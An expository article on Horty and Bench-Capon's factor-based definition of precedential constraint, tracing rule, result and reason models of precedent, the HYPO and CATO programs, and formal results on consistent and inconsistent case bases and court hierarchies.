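# Horty and Bench-Capon's factor-based definition of precedential constraint

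## How earlier theories and programs represented precedent

*A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (2012), by the philosopher John Horty and the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon, defines when past court decisions bind a later court. Under this definition, a court may decide a new case for either side, as long as its decision does not contradict the ranking of reasons implied by earlier decisions. The paper revises two articles that Horty published in 2011, one in the journal *Legal Theory* and one at the main conference on AI and law. It adds a long comparison with the programs and logics that researchers in AI and law had been building since the 1980s.

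Precedent matters most in common law systems such as those of England and the United States, where large parts of contract, tort and property law are not based on statute. Courts made that law by deciding disputes, and later courts have to follow the earlier decisions. Lawyers call this doctrine *stare decisis*, "let the decision stand". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, it covers even decisions that the later court thinks are wrong, unless that court has the power to overrule them. A court without that power can still *distinguish* an earlier case, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. For example, England's Court of Appeal could distinguish decisions of the House of Lords, long the country's highest court, but could not overrule them.

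A theory of precedent has to explain exactly how past cases bind later courts and how much freedom those courts keep. It is hard to do both at once, because a precedent hardly binds later courts if any difference between the cases lets them avoid it.

### Rules, results and reasons

In the most familiar account, the *rule model*, a precedent lays down a rule that binds later courts. Lawyers call the binding part of a judgment its *ratio decidendi*. The legal theorist Larry Alexander, who named the model, defends a strict version of it with Emily Sherwin. In their version, a later court must apply the rule to every case the rule covers and may not narrow the rule or distinguish the precedent.

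The rule model fits badly with what courts do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trustee wrongfully hands trust property to someone who pays nothing for it, and a court rules that the recipient must give it back. In a later case the recipient has also paid nothing, but she has relied on the gift, perhaps by using it as security for a loan. A common law court may let her keep the property even though the earlier ratio covers her. Joseph Raz and others have softened the rule model so that the later court may narrow the old rule, provided the narrowed rule keeps all the old conditions and still supports the old result. But then it is unclear why a lower court should have the power to amend a higher court's rule at all, let alone only in this way.

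The *result model* drops the rule. A precedent controls a new case only when the new facts are at least as strong for the side that won. *HYPO's legacy* (Bench-Capon, 2017) recounts that Horty defended this view against Alexander's in 2004. The model's weakness is that a precedent doesn't control a new case that is stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Horty and Bench-Capon say that one of their motives was to overcome this limit.

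The third answer, the *reason model*, comes from the legal philosopher Grant Lamond's *Do precedents create rules?* (2005). Lamond argued that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat those reasons as correctly weighed. In the trust example, the first court weighed the breach of trust and the lack of payment against the recipient's good faith, and found for the beneficiary. A later court cannot excuse a recipient on the ground that she acted in good faith, because the first recipient did too, and that would imply that the first court was wrong. Reliance on the gift was not a factor in the first case, however, so the later court may weigh it without needing any special power to distinguish the precedent.

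One worry is that a court hostile to a precedent could use any trivial difference to avoid following it, such as the property being land this time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the difference must make the case against the earlier outcome stronger than it was on the old facts. That seems right, but it assumes that judges can make such comparisons, and Alexander denies that they generally can. McBride (2018) argues in *No Reasons* that the core of Lamond's account is equivalent to Raz's rule account. If so, the reason model differs less from the softened rule model than Lamond supposed.

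Lamond offered reasons as an alternative to rules. Horty and Bench-Capon use both. Their rules have reasons as premises and are defeasible, meaning that a rule supports its outcome unless a stronger opposing reason is present. They do not use Lamond's "exclusionary reasons", which are reasons for disregarding other reasons.

Horty and Bench-Capon's most telling disagreement with Lamond concerns what a court settles when it follows a precedent. For Lamond, the court adds the further facts of the new case to a list of facts too weak to defeat the ratio. Horty and Bench-Capon object that a list of single facts is too coarse. If one fact failed to defeat a ratio in one case and a second fact failed in another, a third court might still find that the two together defeat it, without contradicting either earlier decision. To allow this, the model has to rank *sets* of facts.

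### Factors, HYPO and CATO

Ranking sets of facts requires facts that recur from case to case, and raw facts rarely do. Bench-Capon mentions a line of American cases in which judges treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to an automobile. The objects were similar in that each was dangerous but not visibly so.

A *factor*, which captures similarity at that level, is a legally significant fact or pattern of facts that always favours the same side, the plaintiff (π) or the defendant (δ). The standard examples come from US trade secrets law, where a plaintiff complains that the defendant has misappropriated confidential information. Two factors that favour π are that the plaintiff took security measures and that the defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee. A factor that favours δ is that competitors could work out the secret by taking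 the product apart (reverse engineering). The set of all factors present in a dispute is its *fact situation*, and a set of factors that all favour one side is a *reason* for deciding for that side.

The idea grew out of HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and her student Kevin Ashley presented in 1987. HYPO held 33 trade secrets cases and compared them along 13 *dimensions*, aspects of a case that take a range of values, such as the number of people told a secret. It produced arguments in three steps, which Bench-Capon illustrates with *USM Corp v Marson Fastener Corp*, a dispute about the manufacture of blind rivets:

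- The plaintiff's side cites *Space Aero v Darling*, which shares three dimensions with the new case and which the plaintiff won.
- The defendant's side distinguishes it, because USM had disclosed its secrets to outsiders and the *Space Aero* plaintiff had not. It then cites two counterexamples that defendants won, *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries*.
- The plaintiff's side distinguishes the counterexamples in turn, stresses its strengths, and looks for precedents showing that its weaknesses need not be fatal.

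HYPO does not rank *Automated Systems* below *Space Aero*, even though *Automated Systems* shares only two dimensions with the rivet case. It treats one precedent as more "on point" than another only if the first shares with the current case every dimension that the second does, and at least one more. Horty and Bench-Capon's 2012 definition does not rely on counting either. One factor may outweigh several, since the number of factors depends partly on how finely the analyst has divided the facts.

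Ashley then moved to Pittsburgh, where he and Vincent Aleven built CATO to teach law students how to distinguish cases. CATO replaced the graded dimensions with factors that are either present or absent. It had 26 base-level factors, arranged in a hierarchy under 11 intermediate concerns and 5 legal issues. Bench-Capon says its collection had 148 cases, though the usual figure is 147.

Students first had to learn that many differences between cases do not help to distinguish a precedent. If a plaintiff won the precedent, the defendant in a new case can point to pro-plaintiff factors missing from the new case or pro-defendant factors present only in the new case. Any other difference in factors only strengthens the plaintiff's position. The factor hierarchy then helps the plaintiff downplay a distinction. If the precedent involved a bribe and the new case involves deception instead, the plaintiff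 can answer that both factors bear on whether the defendant used improper means.

*An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation* reports that, in a controlled experiment in a first-year legal writing course, CATO was about as effective as small-group teaching by an experienced instructor for basic argumentation skills. The researchers also had CATO's own answers graded blind among the students'. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*, CATO scored among the best in the class on the argument test but below average on writing legal memos.

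Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus later ran versions of both programs as predictors on 184 cases. HYPO gave no answer in 50 of them but was right in about 93% of the rest, while CATO was right in roughly 77% overall. Neither program was designed to predict outcomes, so these scores are respectable. They suggest that factors capture much of what matters in a trade secrets dispute, but they don't show that judges reason with factors. Horty and Bench-Capon concede that nobody has validated the approach against legal practice on a large scale.

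### From cases to rules with priorities

HYPO and CATO lay out arguments for both sides and leave the user to judge which is better. Saying what a court *must* do requires something closer to a logic. Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor supplied much of that logic in *Modelling Reasoning with Precedents in a Formal Dialogue Game* (1998), which turns each precedent into rules.

Imagine that a plaintiff with security measures and a unique product beat a defendant who could show that the product was open to reverse engineering. Prakken and Sartor's method yields two conflicting rules and a priority between them:

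- {security measures, unique product} → π
- {reverse-engineerable} → δ
- the first rule has priority over the second.

Each rule includes *all* the factors on its side. The rules were intended for a formal game of argument between two parties. In his lecture slides from the same year, *Formalizing Adversarial Reasoning with Precedents*, Prakken (1998) describes the game's aim as testing a claim, whereas HYPO had aimed at realistic disputes.

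Each such priority settles very few comparisons. CATO has 26 factors, 13 for each side, so each side has 2¹³ = 8,192 possible sets of factors, and there are more than 67 million pairs to compare. Bench-Capon doubts that courts have decided enough cases to settle them all, even after allowing for comparisons that follow from others. Prakken and Sartor therefore let a party *broaden* a rule by dropping a factor from it while keeping its priority. In the example, the plaintiff in a later case might drop the unique product and claim that security measures are enough. The precedent itself does not justify that claim, so a judge must endorse it.

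Horty and Bench-Capon let the court that decides the precedent broaden it, because the winner's rule no longer has to mention every factor on the winner's side. If the court rests its decision on security measures alone, its rule is {security measures} → π, and later courts must treat security measures as outweighing reverse-engineerability, whether or not the product is unique. A court can constrain later courts less by including more factors in its rule.

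The losing side gets no rule. Prakken and Sartor had made its factors into a second rule, but here they become the reason that the court considered and rejected. The priority therefore holds between two reasons rather than two rules. This brings Lamond's picture of a court weighing reasons into the formal model. It also means that much depends on the court's choice of rule, and Bench-Capon thinks how to determine that choice is still an open question.

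### Theories built from cases and values

Bench-Capon had earlier dealt with the shortage of precedents in a different way. *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values* (2003), which he wrote with Sartor, treats legal argument as *theory construction*. Each party builds a theory that explains the past cases and delivers the result it wants in the new one, and the parties then argue over whose theory is better. A set of social values unifies each theory. A factor favours a side because deciding for that side, when the factor is present, promotes a value that the law ought to serve.

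Their example uses three old cases about wild animals. In *Pierson v Post* a hunter was chasing a fox on open land when another man killed it and carried it off. The hunter lost because he had never possessed the fox. In *Keeble v Hickeringill* a pond owner who lured and shot ducks for a living sued a man who had maliciously scared them away with guns. The pond owner won, although he did not possess the ducks either. In *Young v Hitchens* a commercial fisherman was closing his nets when a rival sped into the gap and took the fish.

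Bench-Capon and Sartor link lack of possession to the value of less litigation, since a clear test discourages lawsuits. They link the plaintiff's ownership of the land to property rights, and earning a living to productivity. The decision in *Keeble* then shows that productivity and property *together* outrank less litigation. The fisherman in *Young*, who lost his case, has no claim to land, so he needs a theory on which productivity alone outranks less litigation. His rival can answer that he too was earning a living.

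A theory that uses values can rank sets of factors that no court has ever compared. Horty and Bench-Capon instead derive their ranking only from past decisions, and where it doesn't rank the competing sets of factors, the court is free to decide for either side.

The two approaches also handle time differently. In theory construction, the parties start afresh with each new case, so the rule they draw from an old precedent can change whenever someone argues from it. In the 2012 model, a court fixes its rule when it decides, and each later decision adds to a standing ranking. The 2012 model makes it clearer what it means for a past decision to *bind*, but it leaves less room to correct a rule that an early court chose badly.

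Experiments with theory construction revealed a problem for both. Alison Chorley and Bench-Capon found in 2005 that a theory explaining every case in a sizeable case base (a set of decided cases) is rare. Even a brute-force search by their program AGATHA produced a theory that decided only 30 of 32 trade secrets cases correctly. Horty and Bench-Capon cite the finding and add that subjective choices in assigning factors may make the problem worse. The finding matters for their project because a definition that requires courts to keep the case base consistent must also cover case bases that were inconsistent from the start.

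### What the model takes as given

The 2012 model starts from decisions that someone has already read and analysed into factors. Judges hardly ever mention factors in this sense, though stock phrases such as "imminent danger" can be a clue. For trade secrets, the analysts also used the Restatement of Torts, a treatise that lists relevant considerations. The model covers the step from factors to outcome but not the step from evidence to factors, where many real disputes happen.

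It also assumes that an extra factor never hurts the side it favours. In Prakken's jogging counterexample, wet weather is a reason not to run, but hot and wet weather together are a reason to run. Horty and Bench-Capon reply that "hot and wet" is then a separate, third factor. This preserves the assumption, but the analyst has to spot every such combination in advance.

Finally, each case comes with exactly one plain rule. Real judgments may offer several rules or none, and the judges in a majority may each offer a different one. Even a single clear ruling can be hard to interpret. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and won against the manufacturer without having a contract with it. The ruling could be about beverages, consumables, or anything that can injure people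 if made carelessly. Horty and Bench-Capon set aside the large literature on such questions, although the answer determines which reason takes priority over competing reasons in the case, and so how many later courts the case binds.

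## From decided cases to a consistent case base

Horty and Bench-Capon write a decided case as a triple ⟨X, r, s⟩. X is the fact situation, r is the precedent rule that the court relied on, and s is the outcome, π or δ. A bar marks the opposing side, so s̄ is δ when s is π, and π when s is δ. A triple has to meet three conditions to count as a case:

- the premise of r contains only factors that favour the side r supports;
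- every factor in that premise is present in X, so that r applies to the facts;
- r supports s, the outcome that the court reached.

These conditions require a case to be coherent, but it need not be well decided. If a court finds for the plaintiff on one weak factor, despite ten strong ones for the defendant, the decision still counts as a case and constrains later courts.

The running example, c1, has three factors for the plaintiff and four for the defendant, so X = {π1, π2, π3, δ1, δ2, δ3, δ4}. The court found for the plaintiff using the rule {π1, π2} → π, which leaves out π3 even though it was among the facts.

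### The ranking that one case creates

The court in c1 treated {π1, π2} as enough for the plaintiff to win despite all the defendant's factors. So {π1, π2} outranks {δ1, δ2, δ3, δ4}, the strongest reason the defendant had. It also outranks any weaker reason made up of some of those factors, such as {δ1} or {δ2, δ4}. A reason that contains π1, π2 and further plaintiff factors is at least as strong as {π1, π2}, so it outranks the same defendant's reasons. Both extensions rely on the assumption that an extra factor never hurts the side it favours.

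The general definition follows the same steps. Write X(s̄) for the factors in X that favour the losing side. A case ⟨X, r, s⟩ ranks a reason Z for the winning side above a reason W for the losing side exactly when

W ⊆ X(s̄) and Premise(r) ⊆ Z.

In words, all of W was present in the case, and Z contains at least the premise of the winning rule. W must come from the facts of the case because the court cannot have rejected a reason that was not there. Z may also include factors that were not in the case. For example, c1 ranks {π1, π2, π9} above {δ1} even if no court has ever considered a case with π9.

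With CATO's factors, c1 would settle 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 of the roughly 67 million comparisons. It leaves open whether π1 alone outranks δ1, and whether {π1, π2} outranks a new factor δ5. If the court had added π3 to its rule, c1 would have settled half as many comparisons.

It therefore matters whether the rule stays as the first court left it. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, discusses what he calls restrictive reinterpretation. To avoid a binding precedent, a court sometimes rereads it as depending on facts that the earlier court did not invoke in its reasons. In c1 this would mean reading π3 into the rule, which would retroactively remove half of the rankings. The triple does not allow this, because r is fixed once the court has decided.

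### From one case to many

A case base, written Γ, ranks Z above W whenever at least one of its cases does. In c2, a second case from *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, the court found for the defendant on δ5 alone, against {π1, π2, π4}. Together, c1 and c2 place {π1, π2} above four of the defendant's factors combined but below a fifth, δ5, alone. These rankings do not contradict each other, because the model does not count factors.

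Horty later made this ranking central to his account of the common law. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), he argued that courts are best thought of as generating a social priority ordering on reasons, piecemeal and in response to particular circumstances, rather than creating and modifying rules.

Only decided cases contribute to the ranking. Suppose a tax authority denies that a woman who moved abroad has changed her tax domicile. She still owns a house in her home country, which favours the authority, and she has bought a bicycle in the new one, which favours her. If no court has weighed a house against a bicycle, Γ does not rank them, even though almost anyone would say that the house matters more. A court could therefore find for her because of the bicycle without contradicting any precedent, and its decision would then rank the bicycle above the house for later courts.

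Horty and Bench-Capon call this treatment of precedent "positivist" because what binds a court depends on what earlier courts decided, whether or not they decided well. They add that it doesn't commit them to a view on whether law in general works this way. The model doesn't distinguish sensible rankings from silly ones, but a theory of how precedents bind arguably shouldn't, because courts have to follow bad precedents too.

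### When decisions contradict each other

A single case ranks any two reasons in at most one direction, but a set of cases can rank them in both. Γ is *inconsistent* if, for some pair of reasons, it ranks each above the other, and *consistent* otherwise.

The simplest way for courts to produce an inconsistency is to decide identical facts X both ways, so that the case base Γ contains both ⟨X, r, s⟩ and ⟨X, r′, s̄⟩. Horty and Bench-Capon prove that this makes Γ inconsistent in their Observation 1.

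1. By the coherence conditions, the premise of r consists of factors in X that favour s, and the premise of r′ consists of factors in X that favour s̄.
2. In the case decided for s, the premise of r′ was therefore among the losing side's factors. So this case ranks Premise(r) above Premise(r′).
3. In the case decided for s̄, the premise of r was among the losing side's factors. So this case ranks Premise(r′) above Premise(r).
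4. Γ contains both rankings, so it is inconsistent.

The proof holds whichever rules the two courts chose, so no choice of rules can reconcile opposite decisions on the same facts.

Cases with different facts can also conflict, depending on the rule each court adopts. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* gives a tax example from 2022. Mr A spent only one month in the new country (π1) but had a permanent job there (δ1), and the court found for his home country because of the short stay. Mrs B also stayed one month and had a permanent job, but she had opened a bank account there too (δ2). The court found for her on the basis of the job alone. The decisions conflict because the first ranks the short stay above the job and the second reverses that ranking. If Mrs B's court had cited both the job and the bank account, the decisions would have been consistent,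 because Mr A's court never weighed that combination.

Canavotto uses a result of Horty's that makes inconsistency easier to find. A case base is inconsistent exactly when it contains two cases decided for opposite sides, and the reason for each decision also holds in the facts of the other case. We can therefore check for inconsistency by comparing each decision for the plaintiff with each decision for the defendant, without searching every possible pair of reasons.

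### Why the ranking is not transitive

If a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, one expects them to prefer tea to water. The ranking of reasons does not work like this. Take three cases, each with a single factor on each side:

- in c6, on facts {π1, δ2}, the plaintiff won, so π1 outranks δ2;
- in c7, on facts {π1, δ1}, the defendant won, so δ1 outranks π1;
- in c8, on facts {π2, δ1}, the plaintiff won, so π2 outranks δ1.

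Now a court faces the new facts {π2, δ2}. It may find for the defendant without making the case base inconsistent. No single case ranks π2 against δ2, so Γ doesn't either, even though chaining the three decisions puts π2 above δ1, δ1 above π1, and π1 above δ2, which suggests that the plaintiff should win.

Horty worries that allowing the chain merges the judgments of three courts, none of which weighed π2 against δ2. The worry is serious because all three courts could coherently have ranked δ2 above π2. The c6 court might rank π1 above δ2 and δ2 above π2. The c8 court might rank δ2 above π2 and π2 above δ1. The c7 court's decision on π1 and δ1 leaves it free to rank δ2 above π2 as well. A transitive ranking would then bind later courts to a view that all three earlier courts rejected.

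Horty and Bench-Capon cite work on judgment aggregation, the study of how individuals' consistent views can combine into a collective view that is inconsistent or that none of them holds. The inconsistency would be harder to excuse if a single judge had decided all three cases.

Other models in AI and law do allow chains. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* notes that Bench-Capon's own 1999 model used the stronger, transitive relation. The theory he built with Sartor, which ties factors to social values, permits transitive reasoning only among factors that promote the same value. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it requires agreement on which value each factor promotes.

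### Living with an inconsistent case base

The 2012 paper's definition of constraint assumes that the case base is consistent and requires later courts to keep it so. Real case law is rarely consistent to begin with, as Chorley and Bench-Capon's experiments had already suggested. The assumption cannot simply be dropped, because adding a case never removes an old contradiction. If courts had to leave an inconsistent case base consistent, no decision would be permitted.

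Horty sketched a reply in his 2011 article in *Legal Theory*: a court need only avoid adding a *new* inconsistency. Canavotto worked this out formally. Let inc(Γ) be the set of all pairs of reasons that Γ ranks both ways. A court may decide X for side s on the basis of rule r exactly when

inc(Γ ∪ {⟨X, r, s⟩}) ⊆ inc(Γ).

If Γ is consistent, inc(Γ) is empty and the original requirement returns.

Canavotto explains the new test through two kinds of precedent. A *defeater* of a proposed decision is a precedent for the other side that conflicts with it, because each decision's winning reason is present in the other's facts. A *supporter* is a precedent for the same side whose winning reason the new decision also cites, and whose facts include every opposing factor now present. The test forbids a decision exactly when it has a defeater and no supporter.

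Suppose that Mr C comes to court after Mr A and Mrs B. He too spent only one month abroad and had a permanent job there, but he also owned a house in his home country (π2). The only reason in his favour is the job. Mr A's case is a defeater, since the short stay outweighed the job in it. Mrs B's case is not a supporter, because she had no house at home and so won against weaker opposing reasons. The court must therefore find for the home country, even though the two precedents contradict each other.

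If a taxpayer has exactly Mr A's facts, however, the court may decide either way, although an identical case is on record. Mr A's case supports a decision for the home country, and Mrs B's supports a decision for the taxpayer, since she won on the basis of the job despite the same short stay. Horty's reply stops contradictions from spreading, but where one already exists, it no longer guarantees that like cases are treated alike.

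Canavotto also proves that an inconsistent case base never puts a court under contradictory obligations. This is surprising, because conflicting norms do produce conflicting duties in standard logics of obligation. The plaintiff's strongest option is a rule citing every pro-plaintiff factor in the new facts. If the test forbids that rule, some precedent defeats it. That precedent was decided for the defendant, for a reason present in the new facts, despite all of the plaintiff's current factors. It therefore supports the defendant's strongest option, which the test must then allow. So at least one side always has a permitted rule.

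The test is also practical to run. The number of pairs of opposing reasons doubles with each added factor, but Canavotto's method needs at most two comparisons per precedent, or at most 296 for a collection the size of CATO's.

When both sides have a permitted decision but each would contradict some precedent, Canavotto suggests treating one decision as better than another if it has fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. In her example, each of the plaintiff's three possible rules has one defeater and at least one supporter, while the defendant's only rule has two defeaters and one supporter, so the plaintiff should win. She leaves open what to do when some of the plaintiff's rules beat some of the defendant's and others lose to them. A more basic difficulty is that the count gives a county court's decision the same weight as one from the Supreme Court, and an abandoned view the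 same weight as the current one.

### Settling conflicts by court rank and date

Lawyers usually deal with clashing precedents by asking which court decided them and when. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adds this information to the model. It builds on *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (Liu and colleagues, 2022), which restates Horty's definitions for classifiers, functions that assign an outcome to each set of inputs.

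A trade secrets example in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) shows why the factors alone may not be enough. One plaintiff won after a dispute in which they had taken security measures but had disclosed the secret to outsiders, and the product was open to reverse engineering. Another plaintiff lost despite having a stronger case. They had also taken security measures, had disclosed nothing, and had been deceived by the defendant, though this product too was open to reverse engineering. In a new dispute, all four factors are present. Under the result model, which the example uses, the new plaintiff must win because their case is stronger than the one that won, and must also lose because it is weaker than the one that lost.

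Their procedure removes precedents in stages:

1. Discard decisions by courts that have no authority over the present one.
2. Discard decisions that a court with the power to do so has since overruled.
3. Discard the court's own earlier decisions that it made *per incuriam*, meaning in ignorance of a binding precedent.
4. Of those that remain, follow the most recent decision of the highest court.

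A simplified version of the English courts illustrates the step from decided cases to a consistent case base. The High Court has to decide a case with six relevant precedents, numbered by date. Plaintiffs won four (1, 2, 4 and 6) and defendants won two (3 and 5). County courts decided 5 and 6, so neither is binding. The Supreme Court decided 1 and later overruled it in 3. The High Court itself decided 4, in conflict with 3 and without the authority to depart from it, so it may disregard 4 as *per incuriam*. That leaves 2, from a court below the Supreme Court, and 3, from the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court's decision prevails, so the defendant wins.

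The stages depend on one another. If a court overruled a precedent in a decision that was itself *per incuriam*, the overruling fails and the old precedent binds again. A court that departed from a precedent which another court had already overruled did nothing wrong. Di Florio and colleagues therefore trace each decision back through the precedents that bound it, and the precedents that bound those. A lower court's rank limits what it may do with the result. In *Cassell v Broome*, the English courts held that the Court of Appeal had to follow a House of Lords decision even if the Lords had reached it *per incuriam*.

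In Gabriel Broughton's earlier model of court hierarchies, a single decision that breaches a higher court's precedent stops the case base from forcing any later outcome. Discarding that decision is closer to what courts do.

Di Florio and colleagues prove that the procedure gives exactly one answer if at least one binding precedent survives and no two surviving precedents from the highest court have the same date. They treat decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous because a court cannot follow reasons that have not yet been published. If two such decisions conflict, the court may decide the new case either way.

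The procedure treats each precedent as either relevant or not, and a court cannot distinguish a relevant one. The trade secrets example also leaves out the courts' reasons, since the result model compares only facts and outcomes. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) brings rules back into the framework and gives an example that uses time and court rank. *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning* (Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori, 2025) instead uses a logic of defeasible obligations to handle case bases that are incomplete as well as inconsistent.

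Ranking courts and forbidding new inconsistencies can be combined. A court could first discard the precedents that have lost their authority and then apply Canavotto's test to any contradictions that remain. This would keep a county court's mistake from counting as a supporter.

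## What a court may decide in a new case

Suppose that a court faces a new fact situation X and that the case base Γ is consistent. The court may decide X for side s on the basis of rule r exactly when

Γ ∪ {⟨X, r, s⟩} is consistent.

The test applies to an outcome together with a rule, so a court may be free to find for the plaintiff for one reason but not for another. The case base *requires* an outcome only if every rule for the other side fails the test.

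### Following and distinguishing

Suppose Γ contains the cases c1 and c2. In c1 the plaintiff won on {π1, π2} against δ1, δ2, δ3 and δ4. In c2 the facts were {π1, π2, π4, δ5, δ6}, and the defendant won under the rule {δ5} → δ. A new dispute has the facts {π1, π2, π5, δ5, δ7}.

The court may follow c2 and find for the defendant on the basis of δ5. This decision would rank {δ5} above every combination of π1, π2 and π5, which is consistent with the two earlier cases because neither ranks any of those combinations above {δ5}.

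The court may not find for the plaintiff on {π1}. That would rank {π1} above {δ5}, but c2 was decided for the defendant on {δ5} even though π1 was present. Finding for the plaintiff on {π1, π2} would conflict with c2 in the same way, so the court may not do that either, even though the plaintiff won on that reason in c1.

However, the court may find for the plaintiff on {π5}. This factor was absent from c2, so no court has yet weighed it against δ5. A court that decides on this basis *distinguishes* c2 and leaves its ranking unchanged. The court may use any reason that includes π5, so it has four permitted rules for the plaintiff, in addition to the three for the defendant.

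A court can therefore distinguish a precedent if the new case has even one new factor favoring the side that lost the earlier case. This is a weak requirement, and Mullins notes that systems of precedent seem to rely on informal limits as well.

A court that finds for the plaintiff also has to choose how far its rule will constrain later courts. If its rule is {π5} → π, a later court that faces only π5 and δ5 must find for the plaintiff. If its rule is {π1, π2, π5} → π, that later court may decide either way, because the new ranking covers only reasons that contain all three factors. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* suggests the three-factor premise for a court that does not think π5 alone outweighs δ5.

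A court also changes the law when it follows an existing rule. In another case, c11, the court applied c2's rule to a dispute in which the plaintiff's factors were π5 and π6. From then on, {δ5} outranks π5 and π6, both together and individually. If c11 comes before the dispute above, the court in that dispute can no longer distinguish c2 on π5 alone. It can still distinguish c2 on {π1, π5}, because neither c2 nor c11 included both factors.

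If the disputes arrive in the opposite order, the first court may distinguish c2 with the rule {π5} → π, and the court deciding c11 then cannot find for the defendant on δ5. Each decision is compatible with c1 and c2 but not with the other decision. The law's requirements can therefore depend on which dispute reaches a court first.

### When a precedent rule binds

Horty and Bench-Capon also describe constraint in terms of the rules that earlier courts used:

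- A rule is *applicable* if its whole premise is present in the new facts.
- An applicable rule is *trumped* if another applicable precedent rule supports the other side and Γ ranks that rule's premise higher.
- A rule is *binding* if it is applicable and no other rule trumps it.

The rules of c1 and c2 both apply to {π1, π2, π5, δ5, δ7}. The rule of c2 trumps the rule of c1, because the c2 court ranked {δ5} above {π1, π2}. Nothing trumps the rule of c2, so it is binding. "Binding" has a weaker sense here than usual, since the court may still distinguish c2.

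Two results connect these definitions to the consistency test. Both use Horty's finding that two opposite decisions conflict only if the facts of each case include the winning reason from the other.

Observation 2 covers cases of first impression, in which no precedent rule applies. The court may decide for either side on any reason present in the facts, because a decision can contradict precedent only if an old rule applies. For example, on the facts {π1, δ1}, the defendant may win on δ1, even though the c1 court found δ1 too weak to outweigh π1 and π2 together.

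By Observation 3, a court can follow a binding rule without contradicting an old case. Suppose that following such a rule, r, did contradict an old case. The old case's rule would apply to the new facts, and r's premise would have been present in the old case but outweighed. The old rule would then trump r, so r would not be binding. Conversely, a court that follows a trumped rule always creates a contradiction, because its decision reverses the ranking by which another rule trumps that one.

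### Whether a court can always comply

A constraint that no decision could satisfy would be useless. A note in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* argues that if any precedent rule applies, some rule must be binding, because there are finitely many rules and so other rules cannot trump every applicable one. The argument fails because the ranking of rules is not transitive, so rules can trump one another in a circle.

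The cases used earlier to explain non-transitivity, c6, c7 and c8, come within one decision of such a circle. They left a court free to find for the defendant on the facts {π2, δ2}. If a court does so, the four cases give these rankings:

- δ1 above π1
- π2 above δ1
- δ2 above π2
- π1 above δ2

The case base is still consistent, because it ranks no pair both ways. A court now faces a new case with the factors {π1, π2, δ1, δ2}. All four precedent rules apply, but each is trumped by another, so none is binding. Following any of them would make the case base inconsistent.

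The court can still comply by making a new rule. It may find for the plaintiff on {π1, π2}, because no earlier court rejected those two factors together. For the same reason, it may find for the defendant on {δ1, δ2}.

A direct proof shows that some such way out always exists if the case base is consistent:

1. Suppose that every rule for either side fails the test. Then even the most cautious rules fail, namely the plaintiff's rule citing all the plaintiff's factors in X and the defendant's rule citing all the defendant's.
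2. The plaintiff's cautious rule fails because of some precedent c′. The defendant won c′ for a reason present in X, although all the plaintiff's factors in X were present in c′.
3. The defendant's cautious rule fails because of some precedent c″. The plaintiff won c″ for a reason present in X, although all the defendant's factors in X were present in c″.
4. The winning reason in c″ was therefore present in c′ and lost there, and the winning reason in c′ was present in c″ and lost there. The two precedents contradict each other, so Γ was inconsistent from the start.

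The note's conclusion about binding rules is therefore wrong, but a court can always comply. Canavotto, using her weaker test, also concluded that a court can always comply when the case base is inconsistent.

### How much the stated reason adds

Under the result model, a precedent controls a new case only if the new case has all the factors that favored the winner and no new ones favoring the loser. Suppose a court faces {π1, π2, δ1} and the relevant precedent is c1. The plaintiff in c1 also had π3, so the new case is weaker in that respect, and the result model does not bind the court to follow c1.

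Under the reason model, the court must find for the plaintiff. The defendant's only possible reason is {δ1}, which the c1 court ranked below {π1, π2}. The absence of π3 does not matter, because the c1 court did not rely on it.

The seven factors in c1 can form 128 fact situations. c1 controls 16 of them under the result model and 32 under the reason model. The reason model never constrains a court less than the result model does. In his 2011 *Legal Theory* article, Horty proved that the two models coincide when every rule cites all of the winner's factors, so they can differ only when a court cites fewer factors than it could have.

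### Why courts may narrow a rule only in certain ways

On Alexander and Sherwin's strict rule model, the c2 court made a mistake. The facts of c2 included π1 and π2, so the rule from c1 required the court to find for the plaintiff. Anyone who defends the court's decision has to explain how a rule can bind courts that are free to change it.

Raz's softened rule model, which builds on work by A. W. B. Simpson, lets courts narrow a rule but not otherwise change it. The narrowed rule must support the outcome of the case that introduced the original rule and of every later case that relied on the original.

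Horty illustrates these conditions with two parents, Jo and Jack, who treat each other's decisions as precedents. Jo lets Emma stay up to watch television because she is nine, although Emma has not finished her dinner. The next night Max, who is twelve, asks Jack if he can stay up too. He has not finished his dinner or done his homework. Jack may narrow Jo's rule to "children of nine or over may stay up, unless they have not done their homework". He may not replace it with "girls may stay up", since that would let a seven-year-old girl stay up, which the old rule did not. He also may not require children to finish their dinner, since Emma would then have had to go to bed.

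In *The Logic of Precedent*, Horty (2025) starts from a group's shared ranking of reasons to explain why courts may make only these changes. He had already shown in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that courts that narrow rules under Raz and Simpson's conditions can reach exactly the same decisions as courts that respect the ranking.

The dispute over {π1, π2, π5, δ5, δ7} shows why. To find for the plaintiff, the court could narrow c2's rule to "δ5, unless π5". This still gives the right result in c2, where π5 was absent, but "δ5, unless π1" would not, because π1 was present. The consistency test gave the same results for {π5} and {π1}. After c11, the exception for π5 also fails, because the c11 court relied on the rule when π5 was present, but an exception for π1 and π5 together still works.

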